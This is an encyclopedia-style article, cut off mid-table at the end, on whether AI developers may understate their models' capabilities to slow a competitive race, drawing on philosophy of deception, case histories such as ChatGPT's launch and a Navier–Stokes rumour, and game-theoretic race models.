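# Understating AI capabilities to avoid a race, and the duty to disclose them

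## What counts as understating a capability

A speaker understates an AI capability by saying or implying that an AI system can do less than the speaker believes it can. The speaker is usually a developer, meaning a company or laboratory that trains advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Developers test their models before release and keep some of them in-house, so they often know what a system can do before anyone else does. A developer may worry that announcing a striking result will make rivals hurry. But governments and the public cannot prepare for an ability they have not heard about. People therefore disagree about whether a developer may play a result down or owes others a candid account of it.

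### How developers measure capabilities, and who reads the results

A capability is what a system can do when someone uses it competently. The simplest way to measure one is to give the model a fixed set of problems and calculate the percentage it solves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes a test for biological weapons risk in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, with and without access to a model. The test measures how much the model raises their success rate. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of tasks a model can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR staff time human experts on a large set of mostly software tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the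 human time. A model with a "50% time horizon" of two hours has an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert two hours.

All of these scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. METR's staff first choose the software that lets the model use tools, and fix spurious failures on a small practice set. They then run the model six times on each task in the main set, and check for cheating and for runs where the limits on the model were too tight. A tester who skips these steps will probably get a lower score from the same model.

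The results reach several audiences at once. On November 5, 2026, METR published a technical study of how far AI was speeding up research at one developer, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The same day, AP (2026) told general readers that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rivals could read the study too, and Anthropic had removed material from it that "could accelerate other AI developers". Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers figures about the company's own research to the public, outside evaluators and governments. Investors also read such figures, since a developer's value depends largely on what its models can do.

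In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a curve showing how well the company's successive models compress text after their first stage of training. The next month Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded with Anthropic's own curve and remarked in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that labs rarely share this kind of data.

In this debate, a race is competition in which developers or states cut safety effort to get ahead or keep up. Two companies that release models quickly but test them fully are competing but not racing. They start racing when one drops a month of testing because the other is about to launch.

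### Three conditions

A developer understates a capability when all of these hold:

1. The developer believes the capability is at some level, X.
2. The developer says or implies that it is lower than X.
3. The developer intends the audience to believe the lower level.

The first condition is that the developer believes its model is more capable than it claims. A developer that thinks its model solves 60% of a test, and says so, has made a mistake if the real figure is 82%, but it has not understated the capability. Philosophers usually treat lying the same way. As James Mahon explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a false statement is not a lie if the speaker believes it. In *Lying and Insincerity*, Marsili treats insincerity as a matter of degree when the speaker is uncertain, and a developer that is nearly sure of 82% has less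 excuse for saying 60% than one torn between the two.

The second condition covers what a speaker implies, so it is broader than most definitions of lying. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Her answer leaves John badly misinformed even though it isn't a lie.

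The third condition excludes understatement as a figure of speech, such as saying that a man who smashed all the furniture was a little intoxicated. The speaker does not intend anyone to take that at face value. The condition requires only that intention, so an understatement that nobody believes still counts.

### One result, eight ways to handle it

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher H. P. Grice (1975) argued that hearers assume a speaker is cooperating by giving as much information as the conversation needs and not saying things that are false or unsupported. From that assumption they infer claims the speaker hasn't stated, which Grice called implicatures. A speaker can break these standards quietly, which is liable to mislead, or opt out openly ("my lips are sealed"). A speaker may also be unable to give enough information without going beyond the evidence. For example, if someone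 asks where a friend lives and is told only "Somewhere in the South of France", they infer that the speaker doesn't know the town.

Now take an invented developer whose new model, properly tested, solves 82% of a hard programming test.

| What the developer does | True or false? | What a reader is likely to conclude | Understatement? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says "the model solves 60%" | False | It solves 60% | Yes, and a lie |
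| Says "over 60%" | True | It solves somewhat more than 60% | Yes, by implication |
| Says nothing | No statement | Usually nothing | No, unless silence amounts to an answer |
| Publishes 82% six months later | True | Nothing until then | No |
| Publishes a report with the figure blacked out | No false statement | There is a figure the developer will not share | No |
| Publishes 82% but gives access to a few users first | True | It solves 82% | No |
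| Says "82%, but some questions may have leaked into the training data", and means it | True | The real ability is uncertain | No |
| Never runs the strongest version of the test, and reports 58% | True of the test it ran | 58% is about the model's best | Depends on what the developer believes |

"Over 60%" is literally true of 82%, but it can suggest a lower figure. Cummins, Sauerland and Solt (2012), in *Granularity and scalar implicature in numerical expressions*, found that people infer an upper limit from such phrases. They propose that "more than 70" suggests "not more than 80" because a speaker who could have used the next round number would have done so. In one experiment, 1,200 people recruited online read that more than a certain number of people had attended a public meeting, then estimated the attendance. Among those asked for a range, the median upper end was 149 for "more than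 100", but only 127.5 for "more than 110" and 100 for "more than 93". Some participants explained that the newspaper would have printed a higher round number if it could.

By the same logic, "over 60%" suggests "not over 70%", or "not over 80%" to a reader who thinks in steps of twenty. The exact ceiling is a guess, because the experiment was about crowds rather than test scores and the answers were scattered, but few readers seem likely to infer a score as high as 82%.

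Cummins and colleagues also found that people infer a weaker upper limit when the number has already been mentioned. Suppose the developer's safety policy requires extra safeguards above 60%, and a regulator asks whether the model has crossed that line. "Yes, over 60%" answers the question and implies little about the margin. In a launch announcement, where nobody had mentioned 60%, the same words would mislead. The developer can also cancel the implication by openly refusing to say more: "Over 60%, and we are not giving the exact figure." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives a similar example, "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do," in which the second clause cancels the implication of the first without contradicting it.

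Silence normally leaves people ignorant rather than mistaken. Mahon illustrates the difference with someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia and someone who believes it is Riga. Some philosophers do count keeping a person from a true belief as deception, but a silent developer doesn't meet the second condition above, because it has neither said nor implied a lower level. The exception is silence that works as a reply. In a 1987 California case that Mahon cites, a prospective juror stayed silent and kept a hand down when asked questions, and the court treated this as a negative answer and found perjury. Similarly, if a developer has promised to announce any model scoring above 80% and says nothing, people will reasonably conclude that it has no such model. METR guards against this kind of inference by warning readers not to treat its published measurements as a complete record of the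 most capable models. Delay, like silence, becomes understatement only if the developer states or implies a lower level, for example if a spokesperson puts the score at "about 60%" in the third month.

A marked redaction openly withholds information, like Grice's speaker who says his lips are sealed. In the Anthropic study, METR told readers that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and described which important evidence it could not discuss. Readers could therefore see that something was missing and roughly how much it mattered, which an unmarked cut would have hidden. Even marked redactions could mislead if a developer redacted only its model's high scores and left readers to judge the model by the low ones.

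Honest hedging can look a lot like "over 60%". When METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it put the 50% time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Cummins and colleagues found that people infer an upper limit from "at least" too. But METR gave the wide interval and explained that only five of its 228 tasks were rated at 16 hours or longer, so the test could not measure how much further the model's ability went. METR was vague because it did not know the exact figure, whereas the developer that says "over 60%" does.

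### When a weak test is an understatement

The last line of the table is harder, because a team can get a low score because it rushed or because it wanted one. Suppose a small team, short of time, runs the programming test without giving the model any tools and gets 58%. The team has underestimated its model, but it hasn't understated the capability, because it believes the score is accurate.

Suppose instead that the team has seen the model do far better with tools in daily use, leaves them out of the test on purpose, and publishes 58% as the model's score so that readers will think the model is weak. The number is accurate for the test the team ran, but the team is relying on readers to assume that a developer reports something near the best score it could get. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts both true but misleading statements and actions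 that convey a false impression as deception. Running a deliberately weak test and publishing the result involves some of both.

An intermediate case is a developer that avoids the strong version of the test so as not to learn the answer. Mahon discusses a parallel case, in which Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Some philosophers say that Michael has deceived Gertrude, even though he had no belief to hide. On a strict reading of the first condition, a developer with no belief about its model's full ability would not be understating it. But few developers are likely to have no belief, because people who avoid a test for fear of the score already expect a high one, and that expectation counts as a belief. If a developer truly has no expectation, its fault is recklessness. An outsider can't tell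 these cases apart using only the 58% figure, and would need to know at least what tools, time and number of attempts the model had.

### Altman's request to cut expectations

On January 20, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked his followers on X to "pls chill and cut your expectations 100x", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025). On its face, this is a developer telling the public to expect less of its models.

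The background suggests that Sam Altman was correcting a rumour, not understating what OpenAI had built. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reported a rumour that OpenAI had secretly achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to learn and perform any intellectual task a human can. Employees' teasers had fed the rumour, as had a post by the writer Gwern Branwen, who speculated that the company might have reached the point where its models could improve themselves. Altman replied that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month. A few days earlier, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had complained of "vague AI hype" and said that many research problems remained unsolved.

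A speaker understates a capability when they present it as weaker than they believe it is, regardless of how far the audience's expectations fall. If people think a model can do everything and the developer knows it can do much less, telling them to expect less brings their beliefs closer to the truth. Nothing in Nolan's account suggests that Altman believed OpenAI had AGI, so the specific denial doesn't meet the first condition. The "100x" is hyperbole, since expectations can't literally be divided by a hundred.

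Altman addressed everyone at once. Some followers believed the rumour. Others had presumably formed a sober view from the results OpenAI had announced the month before for o3, its next reasoning model, or had read reports that the big labs were struggling to improve their models. If those others took the advice, they would have ended up expecting too little. That makes the post a clumsy correction, but calling it an understatement would require evidence that Altman wanted those readers to underrate the models. The record of that month suggests the opposite. Altman had just written on a personal blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025.

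One would expect that sort of optimism from a company with something to sell. Impressive results attract customers, investors and researchers, so developers are usually tempted to present results as stronger or more certain than the evidence supports. A developer that understates its results gives up some of those benefits and needs a special reason to do so. It may want to avoid spurring rivals, or it may have less public-spirited reasons, such as avoiding regulators' attention or making the eventual launch look better. Some developers have also published safety frameworks, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as tying test results to decisions about developing and releasing a model. If the invented developer's framework required extra safeguards at 80%, reporting 60% might calm its rivals, but it would also spare the developer the cost of those safeguards.

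## The argument that quiet announcements slow a race

A developer that doesn't want to spur its rivals can defend a quiet announcement, or even an understated one, with an argument that has four premises:

1. Developers that race cut their safety work.
2. News that one developer has reached a capability makes the others race harder.
3. A quiet or understated announcement weakens that news.
4. The safety gained is worth more than what governments, researchers and the public lose by not knowing.

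The argument fails if any one of these premises is false. There is good evidence that developers react to one another's results, but much less evidence that a developer can stop others from reacting by announcing its results quietly.

### Why racing lowers safety

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), imagines an AI system that works but needs another six months before its makers can control it reliably. A developer with a year's lead can spend those months and still finish first, but one with a month's lead would have to let a less careful rival overtake it. Bostrom adds that in a close race, a developer is at a disadvantage if it uses any safety measure that makes its system worse at its job, for example by making it run a hundred times slower.

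People inside the companies describe the same pressure. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warned that competitive races could lead companies or nations to "deploy untrustworthy AI systems". In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models, and Kaplan said unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on. That summer more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international way of slowing AI development. The signatories said no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. These people are well placed to know, but the claim also gives their employers an excuse not to slow down.

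### How the news speeds up rivals

At the least, a rival learns from an announcement that the capability can be achieved. Bostrom (2011) observes in *Information Hazards* that the "mere demonstration" that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to achieve it, even if they get no details. Suppose a research project costs $15 million and would be worth $50 million if it succeeded. A research director who gives it a 20% chance expects to get back $10 million and turns it down. If a rival's success raises that estimate to 50%, the expected return is $25 million and the project looks worth starting, even though the director has learned nothing about how to do it.

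An announcement can also direct rivals to promising ideas. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk that pointing out a few good possibilities will help someone who would otherwise have to search through countless others. According to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah, *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved researchers onto reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. These models work through a problem at length before answering.

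*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) lists the wish for press attention and investors among the pressures to be first. Wasil and colleagues think publicity was one reason other groups built models like OpenAI's GPT-3 sooner after its release. Investment can also pay for new competitors. They argue that if twenty labs were within three months of the leader, each would feel more pressure to cut back on safety than if only a few labs were that close.

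A quiet announcement should affect some of these mechanisms more than others. A developer can attract less attention from investors by skipping the launch event, and it can leave out technical details that would point rivals to a method. But a modest tone does little to weaken an existence proof, which takes effect as soon as one well-placed person at a rival company hears and believes it.

Bostrom's work on openness also supports silence less than one might expect. His main worry is that publishing code and scientific insights lets rivals copy the leader and catch up, but they cannot copy a model from its test score. He concludes that openness about capabilities has a "mixed effect" because it may worsen a race but also helps society to oversee AI and adapt to it. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that news of a rival's lead can even persuade a developer to give up.

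### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

Before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI tried to estimate the effect of a quiet launch. Its *GPT-4 System Card* defines "acceleration risk" as the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. The company recruited people with strong records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch's timing, publicity and commercial form would affect concrete signs of acceleration. The changes they expected to reduce acceleration included waiting another six months and communicating more quietly than OpenAI had for GPT-3.

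Skilled forecasters thought a quiet launch would slow rivals, but OpenAI published only the direction of their forecasts, so a reader can't tell whether they expected to slow rivals by a week or a year. Their forecast about delaying the launch went untested because OpenAI, which had already spent six months on safety work, released GPT-4 without waiting another six. OpenAI also described its forecasting method as experimental.

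But the company also said it had learned from recent launches that quiet communication could do little to limit acceleration, particularly with "novel accessible capabilities", meaning new abilities that people can easily try for themselves. OpenAI did not name the launches, but ChatGPT, which it had released less than four months earlier, fits the description.

### ChatGPT's quiet launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, with a blog post and a single tweet from Altman. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the team labelled it a "low-key research preview". Many employees didn't notice the launch. Some of those who did had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2023). The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million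 users in five days.

OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT, so its quiet launch wasn't an attempt to understate what the model could do. Liam Fedus, one of its research leaders, recalled that ChatGPT "couldn't even do arithmetic", and the company worried that it would be a dud. The launch is still a fair test of whether a quiet announcement keeps rivals calm, and it didn't keep Google calm. About three weeks later, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022) relayed a newspaper report that Google saw such tools as a "code red" threat to its search business and was massively expanding its efforts to catch up.

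Google also loosened its own checks. An internal presentation described a fast-track review, the "Green Lane", which pressed the staff who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. The company also planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. This went beyond ordinary competition, because Google was prepared to take more risk to keep up.

The public's reaction probably alarmed Google more than the capability itself. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a model that many of OpenAI's customers were already using in their own products. OpenAI had added a chat window that anyone could open, and its users supplied the publicity that OpenAI had skipped. A louder launch might have provoked Google sooner, but by three weeks at most.

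Three years later, in December 2025, Altman also declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini beat ChatGPT on important benchmarks. Muppidi, Drew and colleagues reported that the aim was to push OpenAI's staff to make bigger improvements to ChatGPT.

### Anthropic holds Claude back

Anthropic had already gone further than a quiet launch by not releasing the first version of its chatbot, Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and kept for safety research. In March 2023 it said that it generally did not publish research on improving capabilities, because it did not want to speed up AI progress, and that it also tried to be thoughtful about demonstrations. By then it had begun to offer Claude to users, on the grounds that the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

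*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked at how companies and governments can make their intentions believable through costly signals, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it doesn't follow through. The paper gave Anthropic some credit for the delay, which it took as a sign that the company wanted to avoid "frantic corner-cutting".

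But rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022, as Daily Sabah recounts, and Altman told staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out about two weeks later. OpenAI was already developing a chat assistant and had considered launching it alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. The rumours therefore seem to have brought the launch forward by three or four months, and OpenAI would probably have released something similar anyway.

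Amodei has described Anthropic's part more favourably. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that Anthropic "didn't cause the big acceleration" of the preceding months, and that Google's reaction might matter ten times more than anything else. Both accounts can be true. Holding Claude back kept Anthropic from setting off the public boom, but it did not keep OpenAI from hearing about the model and hurrying. It also left Anthropic behind OpenAI, and the company then spent about three years catching up.

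### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said it outperformed its peers. Some people who followed the company closely thought this broke an understanding that Anthropic would not push the frontier, meaning the best that any developer's models can do. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed that Amodei had committed the company not to meaningfully advance the frontier. Another person, who had discussed the policy with Amodei in October 2022, remembered a plan to build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only the second-best ones. A year before the dispute, a commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* had reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front, but not at it, to avoid speeding up the race.

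Others replied that nobody could point to a public promise. One Anthropic employee recalled a looser policy of thinking carefully about when to release a model. The employee said the company now worked from its written safety policy, which tied the pace of scaling to the progress of its safety measures and did not require it to stay behind anyone. Some also doubted that Claude 3 had moved the frontier, because it did little better than GPT-4, by then a year old, except on one hard science test. But critics cited a prediction in a leaked pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

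Without a written commitment, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic broke one. This uncertainty also weakens the race argument, because restraint calms rivals only if they expect it to last. Even investors, employees and sympathetic observers disagreed about what Anthropic's policy was, so a rival had little reason to rely on it.

### A rumour about Navier–Stokes

In September 2026 OpenAI openly said that it had reacted to news about someone else's result. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI system's solution to the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. On September 1, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the seven. The same day they set an unreleased model to work on all the problems still open. About 10,000 AI agents,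 working together, solved Navier–Stokes 88 hours after the first agents started.

Willison calculated that all the text the agents produced would have cost $15 million at OpenAI's public prices for GPT-6 Astra, though the actual cost of the internal model is unknown. Altman had heard that Anthropic's models were behind the breakthrough and wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too," as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

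The rumour was badly exaggerated. It came from work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Their result concerned the Euler equations, a version of Navier–Stokes without viscosity, and did not solve one of the prize problems. The two were collaborating privately, not on an Anthropic project, and used OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. They had announced nothing because they first wanted to turn a nearly unreadable AI-written proof into a proper paper. Yet a version of the news reached OpenAI only ten days after they verified the proof by computer.

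OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and Scientific American reported an emphatic denial from Sébastien Bubeck, one of those researchers. OpenAI considers it unlikely but possible that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. If OpenAI is right, a rumour that included no method was enough to start the effort. The rumour served as evidence that the result was possible, although, as far as anyone has shown, nobody had yet achieved it.

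OpenAI gives a second reason for starting, a sudden improvement in its own model, so it might have tried the problems soon anyway. It also says it kept its usual safeguards throughout, which would make this competition rather than a race. But the hurry did lower standards on the other side, where Buckmaster and Alpöge published sooner than they wanted to and Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the write-ups.

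Evidence this direct is rare, because companies seldom explain why they sped up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) contrasts the case with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI expanded a cybersecurity programme shortly afterwards, but Ding concludes that it's impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

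### Would a denial work better than silence?

Anthropic in 2022 and the two mathematicians in 2026 stayed quiet, but silence doesn't stop rumours. Someone who favours understatement could therefore argue that a developer should go further and play down what its system can do. If Anthropic had told people in November 2022 that its chatbot was a crude prototype, Altman might not have hurried.

That would have worked only if OpenAI had believed the denial over its own sources, and only until people could try the model. It would also have been risky, since Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire because someone who discovers the attempt may infer that the secret is valuable. Bostrom also suggests that secrets about military technology may leak faster as the leader pulls further ahead. If AI works the same way, a developer will find it hardest to hide its biggest advances,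 which are the ones most likely to alarm its rivals.

When a rumour exaggerates a lab's progress, the truth may calm rivals better than silence or understatement. "We have a result on Euler, not on Navier–Stokes" would have described a smaller lead than OpenAI imagined. That could matter for safety, since *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that a competitor who overestimates a rival may put too much into capability. Candour would have helped Anthropic less in 2022, because the rumour about its chatbot was true.

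### What the extra time is worth

Even when silence works, it works only for a limited time. Anthropic's chatbot stayed secret from OpenAI's leaders for roughly six months, and the Euler result stayed secret for ten days. A developer has to weigh the time gained against what other people could have done with the information.

Wasil and colleagues favour more caution about publishing, but they accept that it may deprive outside researchers of the information they need to find flaws in a system. It may also delay the system's benefits to the public, although they expect that delay to be small. Secrecy would protect a careless developer's lead too, and they say that their case relies on the leading developers being relatively responsible.

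Supporters of quiet announcements also point out that a developer can publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one. This is a better reason for withholding a result than for understating it. A developer that reports 60% when it believes the true figure is 82% must later retract the lower figure as well as publish the higher one, and by then other people may have relied on the lower one. Withholding a result isn't fully reversible either. If a government needed six months to prepare for a model that can break into computer systems, publishing the result later doesn't restore the preparation time it lost.

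## What formal models say about hiding and revealing capability

ChatGPT's launch and the Navier–Stokes rumour show that developers react to one another's results, but nobody can rerun either episode with more or less publicity. Game theorists instead model simplified races in which they vary only what the competitors know. Although these models can't predict what OpenAI or Google will do, they show what one must assume to conclude that secrecy makes a race safer, and fairly small changes to those assumptions reverse the conclusion.

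### Two teams trading safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

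A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds instead, the team gets 1 minus the "enmity" between them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, which means a team thinks a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, the team thinks the two are equally bad.

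The maximum capability determines how much skill matters compared with reducing safety. If the maximum is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up slightly more than 0.1 of its safety. If it is 10, a team usually gains very little by reducing safety.

Now suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, and neither knows any capability, even its own, so each has an even chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by 0.01, an average loss of 0.005. A win is worth 1 at complete safety and less at any lower level, so the gain never exceeds the loss, and both teams choose complete safety.

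If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has more reason to take risks than a strong one. It will win only if its rival is even weaker, so taking risks is less likely to spoil a win. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety at its capability divided by one plus the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. When enmity is 1, safety is half of capability, so a team at 1.5 chooses 0.75 and a team at 0.4 chooses 0.2.

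If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1. The other team can overtake it by choosing a safety level slightly more than 0.1 below the leader's. This is worth doing whenever it leaves the other team with any safety, because losing is worth nothing to a team with an enmity of 1. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety to 0.1. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can choose complete safety, because the other team can't pass it even with no safety.

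The table gives the risk of disaster for a close pair of teams, a distant pair, and the average over all possible pairs.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 and 0.4 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The stronger of two random teams has an average capability of 4/3, so with private knowledge it chooses an average safety of 2/3. The average risk with public knowledge is 5/12, or 42%. This average weights the risk at each capability gap by how often that gap occurs, and small gaps are more common than large ones.

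Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the safest condition because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. A developer that times its models against human experts is no longer in that position. When it decides whether to announce a result, it is choosing between private and public knowledge, and in this example making the knowledge public raises the average risk from 33% to 42%.

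The average combines opposite results, since publicity is disastrous for the close teams and removes all the risk for the distant ones. Whether openness is safer on average also depends on the enmity. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the same formulas give a risk of 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams know both capabilities, so openness is safer. Bova and colleagues show that developers could also lower the enmity, in effect, if they all promised to give a share of any enormous profits to good causes, because this would narrow the gap between what the winner and the losers get.

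### When the stronger team can lose

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. They add a number, *m*, for the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how surely a higher score brings victory. If two teams have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first one's chance of winning is

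*e*^(*m k*₁) / (*e*^(*m k*₁) + *e*^(*m k*₂)).

When *m* is 0, each team has a 50% chance of winning whatever it does. A team that scores 0.2 higher than its rival has a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6 and 98% when *m* is 20.

At very low decisiveness, the race is safe whatever the teams know, because a team that cuts corners takes on real danger for almost no advantage. Private knowledge is the most dangerous condition in the middle range, and public knowledge becomes the most dangerous only when decisiveness is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, and public knowledge overtook private knowledge as the most dangerous condition when *m* was 6.

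The switch happens because secrecy and openness create danger in different ways. In an open race, the danger comes from close rivals who each want a small edge. As decisiveness falls and luck matters more, a small edge is worth less, and both teams quickly return to safer choices. In a secret race, the danger comes largely from teams that know they are weak and assume their rivals are probably stronger. These teams become safer much more slowly as decisiveness falls.

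Openness may not add much risk even in a highly decisive race. In the extreme case, where the higher score always wins, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% with the values from the simulation, whether knowledge is private or public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would see it was far behind and give up. He offered no proof. The US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by showing credibly what it had. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, publicly demonstrated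 a real capability to a close rival, and it led the United States to speed up a programme it had neglected. These cases help to explain the model but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works. A developer that improves its models by scaling up a familiar method is therefore in a more decisive race than one looking for a new method, and the same company may be doing both. Their model has a single winner, whereas AI developers have overtaken one another several times. In a forum post about the paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

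Both models assume that teams calculate their best choice, but people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised the risk of a setback at the end. The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. When they looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when behind.

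The second finding fits the assumption that players who are behind take risks. But it came from an unplanned analysis, and the players were risking their own payoffs, not a disaster for everyone. The experiment also didn't compare races where players could see each other's moves with races where they couldn't, so it can't settle whether secrecy helps.

### A safety warning that rivals also read

Ding's model, motivated by Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, lets a developer choose who knows what, whereas the models discussed so far fix this in advance.

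A lab has just finished a safety test. It knows whether the test found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, and whether its own research has reached an advanced stage. If it has found a danger, it can publish a warning or stay silent. It can't fake the evidence, and the warning contains no benchmark scores or technical methods. Outside defenders respond to a warning by taking a precaution, such as patching software. A rival lab sees whether there is a warning, then either keeps to its schedule or speeds up. The following quantities determine what the two labs do:

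- *b* is the lab's benefit from warning. It includes protection from an accident that would hurt the lab too, plus any outside reward.
- *C* is the highest possible cost of preparing a warning. The actual cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *C*.
- *K*_H and *K*_L are what an advanced lab and a less advanced lab lose if the rival speeds up. *K*_H is larger, because an advanced lab has a more valuable lead.
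- *q* is the share of dangerous findings that come from advanced labs.
- *u* is how likely the rival must think it is that the lab is advanced before speeding up pays. The rival wants to catch up with an advanced lab, but it also knows that rushing is riskier when the danger is real.

If the rival speeds up after a fraction *x* of warnings, a lab expects to lose *K x* by warning, where *K* is *K*_H or *K*_L. It therefore warns only if preparing the warning costs less than *b* − *K x*, so the share of labs that warn is (*b* − *K x*)/*C*.

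Ding's Theorem 1 gives the only equilibrium in which labs issue warnings at all. The rival never speeds up after silence. If *q* is no higher than *u*, it never speeds up after a warning either. If *q* is higher than *u*, it speeds up with probability *x* = *b*/*b*†, or always if *b* is at least *b*†, where

*b*† = *K*_H + (1 − *q*) *u* (*K*_H − *K*_L) / (*q* − *u*).

If *q* = 0.6, *u* = 0.4, *K*_H = 2, *K*_L = 1 and *C* = 5, then *b*† is 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1)/0.2, or 2.8. If *b* is 1.4, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. Advanced labs warn in (1.4 − 1)/5, or 8%, of cases, and other labs in (1.4 − 0.5)/5, or 18%. The next table shows what happens if a government offers a reward that raises *b* to 2.1.

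| | *b* = 1.4 | *b* = 2.1 |
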